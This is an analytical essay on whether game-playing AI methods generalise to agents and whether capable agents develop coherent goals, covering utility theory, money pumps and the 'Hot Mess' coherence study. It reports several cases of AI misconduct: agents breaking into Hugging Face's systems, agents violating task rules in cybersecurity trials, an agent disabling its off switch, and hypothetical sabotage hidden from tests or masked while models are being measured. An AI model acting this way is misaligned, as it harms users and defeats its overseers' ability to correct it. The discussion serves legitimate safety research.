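Quick, harmless replays are especially hard to do without. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million training games had been a six-month project, running them one after another would have taken 22 million years. With 5,000 projects running at once, they would still have taken 4,400 years, and people would have had to live with the failures.

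The forum poster similarly argued that nobody can build a training environment as complex as the real world. The MIRI staff member doubted that anyone needs to. Developers might train AI programmers, use them to help train AI scientists, and use those to help build something more capable. Companies are already buying large numbers of virtual training environments, and nobody knows how realistic these have to be. This is a different and better argument than the one about n variables. It depends on whether skills learned where practice is easy and success is easy to check carry over to tasks where both are hard.

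### What people concluded in 2017 and 2018

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that came just before AlphaZero, had already prompted an argument about this question. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom".

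As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, progress would be gradual because every field needs its own accumulated knowledge and special components, which many companies would supply. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. It used one network where the earlier AlphaGo had used two, and it passed human level after three days of self-play. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against such speed.

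He conceded that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specialised even for systems as general as people, a less general system like AlphaGo should not have improved so fast. He challenged the other side to write down the assumption it would now need, that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast learner could not quickly discover or absorb from people.

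Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could grow compared with everyone else, over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of the many simple, general tools in computer science that outdo people, such as methods for sorting lists. Most useful software, he argued, combines so many of these tools in such complicated ways that the main problem is managing the complexity. He therefore didn't expect one more tool to let its owners overtake the world, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. He thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

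Language models now provide some of that evidence, and it does not fully support either man's view. Their basic design is simple for systems that can do so much, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they got their breadth from an enormous amount of human writing, the sort of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Nor does any company have a large lead. On GDPx, a test of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 9% and 12%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence of how fast a skill can grow when a system can generate its own practice, but it did little to show where general knowledge would come from.

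In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) disputed that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero had started from a blank slate. People had given them the rules, the tree search and a type of network suited to a board. Marcus argued that AI for the wider world would need much more built in, including ways to represent objects, places and causes. MuZero soon managed without built-in rules for its search, and language models later learned a good deal about objects and causes from text with very little of his list built in. The list has held up poorly, but his observation that AlphaZero owed much of its success to what people had supplied still holds. It applies to language models too, since people wrote most of what they learned from.

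### What carries over from games

A copy of AlphaZero trained on one game is no use in another, but the same training method worked for chess, shogi and Go. The method combines self-play, tree search, and trial and error in which the outcome can be judged with certainty. Experiments on language models have tried these components separately, and the results differed considerably between components.

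The Chinese company DeepSeek tried two of them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a language model that had learned from text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote several solutions. Solution i received a reward r_i, and training made the solution more or less likely according to

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

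Suppose the model writes 16 solutions, of which four are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards solutions like the four correct ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

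This was enough to produce long chains of reasoning without worked examples to imitate. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, it reached 86.7%.

DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's, and reported that it did not work well. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves. A language model chooses each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of around 128,000, so there are about 2.7 × 10^20 possible sequences of four choices. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. It also needed a network to evaluate half-finished reasoning, as AlphaZero's v evaluates a position in mid-game, and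 DeepSeek found this network hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that search might help a finished model answer questions, but it had not managed to make the search and the network repeatedly improve each other.

That loop did work for AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's method and writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks every step. DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of that year's six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second system solved a fourth problem, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some proofs took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

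Lean restores everything in the table above: exact rules, a fully visible proof state, unlimited retries and a conclusive verdict. DeepSeek had the retries and a verdict on the final answer, but no reliable way to judge the steps in between. The two projects differed in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Together, though, they suggest that AlphaZero's full method carries over to fields that resemble a board game in these respects, and that trial and error with a conclusive verdict carries over more widely.

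In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model by having it play copies of itself at Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. Its scores rose by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning, although it had practised neither. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player helped less, and adding tic-tac-toe and a negotiation game to the self-play helped more. The researchers found that the model used the same methods in poker and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

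Something learned in a game can therefore carry over, provided that the player is a language model with other abilities for the game to draw on. The gain for a stronger model was only 2.0%. Gains in small models also call for caution, because some models evidently have abilities that almost any further training brings out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a related model with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

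The forum poster had predicted that a language model that learned to play chess might pick up search routines useful for other tasks, but no desire to win. *SPIRAL* fits the first half of this prediction and did not test the second. The model carried over a way of thinking about problems, which makes a general agent more capable without giving it an aim. Companies have good reason to pursue this kind of training. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that if developers run out of good text to train on, they could instead use data that AI systems generate through their own interactions.

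### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests general agents on small turn-based games that they have not seen before. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves and what its goal is, and reach that goal. People can solve all the games. When the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, according to the website Noqta, or 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures.

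Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, but only the 62.7% should be compared with the earlier scores.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the second preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

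| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Second harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the standard runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and used those rules to plan.

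In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already argued that the harness matters. It reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. No model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Some of what looks like an inability to pursue a goal for long may therefore be a failure to remember what has already happened, which engineers can fix without changing the model.

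These results are better evidence than chess in the dispute about general agency. AlphaZero had to be given the rules and the winning condition, and it needed a vast number of practice games, so it could not have started on these games. Astra worked out the rules and what counted as winning for itself. The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that skill at games can extend beyond the games a system trained on.

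The games are still much simpler than the real world. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize says a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and the same action always has the same effect. The games also don't test whether an agent keeps the same goal for long, because the notes in the standard harness last for only one game and the next game has a different goal.

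### Longer tasks and vaguer ones

METR's time horizons are closer to the kind of evidence needed for the argument about general agents. The 50% horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In 2026, it reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. METR's January 2026 table put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

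In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten working weeks in a year.

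A horizon of a week does not mean that someone can hand over a week's work and expect to get it back finished, since the model fails half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested a simple model of how reliability falls with length. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

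S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. With h at 40 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of only 35 minutes. In this model, an agent needs a tenth of the errors per hour to do a task ten times as long equally well. The staff member's step from n to 100n therefore asks for a great deal of extra reliability, even if nothing about the task changes except its length.

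METR's update included work that needs judgment, which no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the result, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

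Tests on real work give a similar impression. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. In another test, GDPx, agents had eight hours of clock time for each task and worked in realistic settings, such as a finance job with thousands of files. Tamindir reports that the best model completed 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores, according to SemiAnalysis. The companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they may benefit from results that suggest models need more of it.

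The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons like METR's badly overstate what AI can do on real research. Tests favour clear-cut tasks because a machine can mark them. He points to OpenAI's figures on its own work, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. This is a fair warning about how long a task AI can complete now, but it is weaker evidence about how fast that length is growing, because four months covers only slightly more than one doubling on METR's trend and the figures come from one company.

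These results suggest that knowing for certain whether the agent won matters more than the size of the game. General agents have coped with unknown rules, hidden information and very little practice, and they improve fastest where a program can check whether they succeeded. The staff member's alternative route, from AI programmers to AI scientists, is therefore important, because if agents that are good at checkable work can speed up AI research, developers may find ways to train agents for work that can't be checked this way. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. However, choosing a research direction is one of the tasks where success is hardest to check.

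### Do capable systems have to be agents?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler draws almost the opposite lesson from narrow systems, arguing that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building a general agent. He suggests looking at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do, instead of imagining a single mind with goals. Research and development produces services, such as translation, that each perform a bounded task. As AI automates more of the research, it can produce new services faster, until they cover everything people want done. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

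AlphaZero fits this account. Each trained copy is a superhuman service for one game, and the generality lies in the process that made it, which includes DeepMind's engineers. Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. He separates learning from competence because a trained system can be extremely competent yet unable to learn anything else. On this view, the existence-proof argument wrongly attributes generality to the trained system instead of its development process. The history of games shows that people can keep producing narrow superhuman systems, and these might be enough to meet people's needs.

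Gwern had already answered an earlier version of this idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would outcompete tools that only give advice, partly because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its answers. For example, a car that brakes is more useful than one that only recommends braking. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on.

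AlphaZero supports the second argument on a small scale, since it plays far better when its search can choose which positions to examine. But this ability did not give it any aims outside chess. Gwern's argument explains why developers would add the power to act and choose, but not how far the resulting system's aims would extend.

Gwern has turned out to be right on the commercial question. AI companies now compete to sell agents that act for hours without approval, and agents do much of the work of producing new AI, which Drexler hoped more limited tools could do. Drexler's picture still holds in a weaker form, because these agents mostly do bounded jobs that users give them and stop when the job is done. He expected that a system could know a great deal about the world and still keep safely to a narrow task, such as language translation. He also acknowledged that researchers needed to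 study what conditions would lead to agent-like behaviour in a collection of services. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also had a bounded task. In GDPx's alignment tests, according to Tamindir, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

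## Do general agents become more coherent as they become more capable?

An agent that breaks the rules of its task might be pursuing an aim of its own, or it might have lost track of what it was doing. If it has a stable aim, its violations should together advance that aim, and a more capable agent would advance it further, whereas violations made in confusion should serve no common purpose. Most of the projected dangers of general agents involve a stable aim, so it matters whether agents become more coherent as they improve, meaning that their choices come closer to fitting one consistent set of preferences.

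### How consistent choices become a single scale

The theoretical side of the debate starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
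- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to a certain B, and prefers a certain B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

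An agent meets all four conditions exactly when we can give every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent always chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility,

EU = p₁ · u(x₁) + p₂ · u(x₂) + …,

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

AlphaZero's scores put a win (+1), a draw (0) and a loss (−1) on one scale. A human player who needs only a draw to win a tournament might prefer a certain draw to a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. That gamble is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on AlphaZero's scale, so this player must value a draw at more than 0.8. People set AlphaZero's scale before it played any games, though it could still make inconsistent estimates, as Leela did for rotated boards. A general agent's preferences come from other sources, such as the text it learned from, several kinds of later training and its user's latest message, and nothing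 guarantees that they will fit on one scale.

The usual reason for expecting a capable agent's preferences to be describable by utilities is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If it starts with a cherry, it will pay a penny to swap the cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. It then has a cherry again but is three pence poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle to take more. No utilities can describe these preferences, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

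*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs an argument inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky. According to this argument, an agent that violates the conditions of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. A sufficiently sophisticated AI will not be open to such losses, so it will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people have further concluded that such an AI will gather resources and resist shutdown, like Omohundro's chess robot.

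### Does maximising something mean having a goal?

In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step, arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a robot that only twitches, we can assign utility 1 to whatever it would in fact do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. The robot then gets the highest possible utility at every moment, yet it doesn't seek resources or try to stay switched on.

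This works because the utilities belong to whole histories of the world instead of to end results. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. An agent that goes round the loop of fruit might also want to go round it. The loop is a loss only if the agent cares solely about which fruit and how much money it has at the end, and the theorem doesn't require that.

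Shah also observed that in a world without chance, the theorem's continuity and independence axioms don't apply, because they are about probabilities. The main remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and it would be very strange if a threat to humanity followed from that. He still thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents for practical reasons, but he argues that the conclusion has to rest on those reasons because the theorem can't support it.

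One critic replied that training would eliminate strange preferences about histories, because an agent that wastes effort going in circles will score badly if training scores later results. But this reply adds an assumption about training, which is what Shah had asked for. The assumption holds for AlphaZero by design, since its score depends only on how the game ends. For language-model agents, it holds to varying degrees. Testing whether their finished code works rewards a result, but having a person rate each step may reward looking sensible along the way.

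Grace accepts that a coherent agent could twitch forever, but she doubts that many agents would end up that way. An observer can always invent preferences that make an agent's behaviour look coherent, but whether the agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the view. The second is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

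In her AI example, an assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

Grace describes three ways such conflicts might lead to more coherent agents. An agent might reform itself, its makers might correct it or select a better one, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the reformed agent to want roughly what it wanted before but to waste less effort, like a company that stops hiring chief executives who reverse their predecessors' plans. That would make it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

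Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after a very long period of evolution, and an agent with nothing like internal preferences might not be subject to the pressure at all. The pressure from makers is probably the most relevant to current agents, because companies have obvious reasons to fix an assistant that overpays for gyms. But this pressure needn't give the agent aims of its own. In another of Grace's examples, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then their AI buys them one for $15 because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The AI is consistent, but its preferences differ from its owner's, and correcting it would bring them closer to the owner's.

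### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the claim that inconsistent agents must lose out, focusing on completeness. Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would. Many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

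The agent may then seem open to a money pump. It starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it might swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then swap the album for the egg, which would leave it with what it started with minus the dollar.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't violate its preferences, because it didn't prefer the egg to the album. He argues that an agent using this rule can avoid every money pump that targets gaps in its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards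 from the last one. So no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation.

One critic was not persuaded and said that an agent with no preference between two things would let a trader swap them in whichever direction completed the money pump. Thornley's rule blocks this move. The same critic compared Thornley's agents to rocks, which can't be exploited because they have no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but did not lose out. Thornley replied that an agent could be as powerful as anyone liked and still have a gap in its preferences between two options.

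Another commenter agreed that such an agent was possible but thought it would differ only slightly from a utility maximiser. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many might behave quite differently.

A third exchange produced a better objection, about an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it takes C, it will later pay a penny to move up to B and another to reach A. An agent that foresees this will choose A at the start, even if that costs a penny, to avoid paying two. But if nobody offers the later trades, it might choose C. It is in effect paying a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley agreed that this looks odd and even irrational, though the agent never ends up with something it likes less than another available option. He also became less sure that an AI would know in advance which trades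 it would face. Without that knowledge, the case for expecting transitive preferences is stronger.

Thornley seems to be right about what mathematicians have proved, but his rule has a practical drawback, because an agent has to remember what it turned down, or at least behave as if it did. A language-model agent that has forgotten the start of a long job could give up the egg and the dollar on Monday and accept the egg alone on Friday.

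Gaps in an agent's preferences might also be useful. The agent in the earlier calculation disabled its off switch because it preferred winning to being switched off. An agent with a gap between finishing its work and being switched off might have no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent the shutdown. One participant in the debate suggested studying agents that nobody can exploit but that don't maximise utility, because it may be very hard to make a maximiser accept correction.

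### Would a capable AI bother to avoid exploitation?

Bales raises a different doubt, about continuity. Suppose an agent considers some outcome so terrible that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, and a penny to avoid any smaller risk. This violates continuity, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything, since it gets a little safety for its penny. An AI that cared about human suffering might well treat infinite suffering this way. So continuity lacks the support from money pumps that philosophers have offered for the other conditions. (Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he doesn't argue the point in detail.)

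His larger objection is that protection against money pumps may not be worth the drawbacks. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as in the fruit example. Alice might rank three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board would then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies survive this, presumably because few people can exploit it or because voting has other benefits.

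A money pump can harm an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences is still vulnerable to fraud, threats and better-informed traders. Bales points out that developers might do better to spend their effort teaching the agent about financial markets. Perfect consistency is also too hard to compute if the agent describes the world in fine detail. And an AI with circular preferences would have a reason to keep them. If it preferred C to A, it would not want to build a successor that paid to exchange C for A.

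Bales defends a weaker claim, that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI towards consistency, particularly in situations that it often meets and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Grace's conclusion is similar, and both allow for an agent that handles its user's money very consistently but behaves inconsistently in untested situations. Even complete consistency would reveal little about the agent's goals, as Shah argued and Bales agrees. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect agents to become somewhat more coherent, but no estimate of how much.

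### Measuring a hot mess

The most direct experimental test comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. Their method is to put the same question to the same model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

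Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is then the share of the error that comes from variance,

error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where each total adds up all the questions in a set. Suppose the right answer is 1.

| The model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
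|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 or 0.2, equally often | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 or 1.01, equally often | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The model that always answers 0.6 is never right, but it is perfectly coherent by this measure. The model in the last row has very little error, but it gets the worst possible score for coherence because all of that error is scatter.

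Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of distances. For software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They did this work in the summer of 2025, so the models they tested are well behind the best of 2026.

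The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions produce both long reasoning and mistakes, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence. Some questions may have only one or two answers that a short argument can support, but many that a long argument can. Longer attempts at such questions would then produce more varied answers regardless of the model.

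Model size had mixed effects on coherence. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors became slightly less coherent, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks did better overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

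Averaging several answers to the same question made errors more coherent. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the table's second row, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. As in AlphaZero's search, averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the answers share. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

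Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This may seem to conflict with the main finding. Hägele and colleagues favour one possible explanation, that a larger budget gives a model more room to notice and correct its mistakes. By contrast, a model that reasons for far longer than it normally would on a question may be struggling.

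"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An important exception is goals that developers reward by mistake, as happened with the boat in CoastRunners. In such cases, the researchers fear that bias, meaning consistent error, will come to dominate as models improve.

### Varied means and varied ends

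The forum user RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this use of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A very capable model with a tiny bias and a small but larger variance would count as highly incoherent, but could still pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as coherent. RobertM also thinks the paper's summary overemphasizes the cases in which larger models were less coherent, because in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size.

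Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He agrees that the effect of model size is complicated but considers the effect of task length extremely robust. He says AI companies work hard to reduce errors but do little to influence how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. If a model's bad behaviour is mostly variance, different copies are less likely to work towards the same outcome, and a single copy is less likely to do so consistently over time. Scheming against people would show up as bias, because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

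This is reasonable when the unwanted outcome is what the researchers measure. One commenter gave the CoinRun agent as an example of a competent system whose failures are consistent because it has the wrong goal. But under this measure, an agent that pursues one goal in different ways can look as if it has different goals. A chess program may win with a rook sacrifice in one game and a slow endgame in the next. It would look erratic if we compared its moves with a single model answer, but it would have no error if we compared only the results.

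Hägele and colleagues mostly compared results, which avoids the simplest form of this problem. For example, two different software repairs counted as the same if they passed the same tests. For some open-ended safety questions, however, they measured how much the content of the answers varied, and a model could give many different answers that serve the same purpose.

Even a measure based on software tests can miss a consistent aim. An agent might always sabotage the program it is writing but hide the fault in a different place each time, so that one of ten tests fails at random. Each test then passes 90% of the time, so its bias² is 0.1² = 0.01, its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. Nine-tenths of the agent's error counts as incoherent, even though its aim never changed. An honest agent that misunderstood a date format and failed the same test every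 time would score 0. RobertM also points out that a scheming model might behave well while people were measuring it.

Games provide another exception. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, since the opponent can exploit any pattern. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that such play would count as incoherent however good it was. This happens only if the researchers score the choices instead of the long-run results, but for many real tasks nobody knows in advance which to score.

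One of the paper's authors conceded in the same discussion that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. That term fairly describes what the study measured, but it may still be too broad. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the results mix at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. A more informative way to find out whether an agent has an aim is to change the consequences of its actions, as Lynch and colleagues did with the models that judged transcripts.

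### Stated preferences and goals that drift

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for utilities that would explain the choices. The larger models' preferences were more consistent and came closer to fitting a single scale.

The two findings are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes in the same order whenever asked and still make scattered mistakes in a long programming task. *Utility Engineering* is the better test of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it measures preferences directly. But when a model has to pick one of two options, a gap in its preferences can look like a preference or like indifference. Thornley's test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes. The choices are also hypothetical,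 and a model that consistently says it prefers one outcome to another has not shown that it would overcome obstacles to bring that outcome about, which is what Soares meant by wanting.

Studies of goal drift come closer to that, because they follow an agent through a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then pressured them with competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text as it got longer. These models are older than those in the *Hot Mess* study, and newer agents complete much longer tasks, which they could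 hardly do if they kept forgetting the task.

A commenter on RobertM's post helps to reconcile these results by distinguishing two kinds of coherence. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to make many actions or parts work together, while "relative coherence" is how well the parts work together compared with how well they could. The commenter gives the example of Google, which had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more now. Language-model agents have clearly gained absolute coherence, since they can direct thousands of steps towards one result. The evidence on their relative coherence is mixed, but an agent does not need much of it to be dangerous, just as a large company with quarrelling departments can still ruin a small competitor.

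Drift makes an agent less reliable at its assigned work, but it would also disrupt any long plan of the agent's own. The notes and memory tools that developers add to keep agents on task could help an agent carry out either the assigned work or its own plan.
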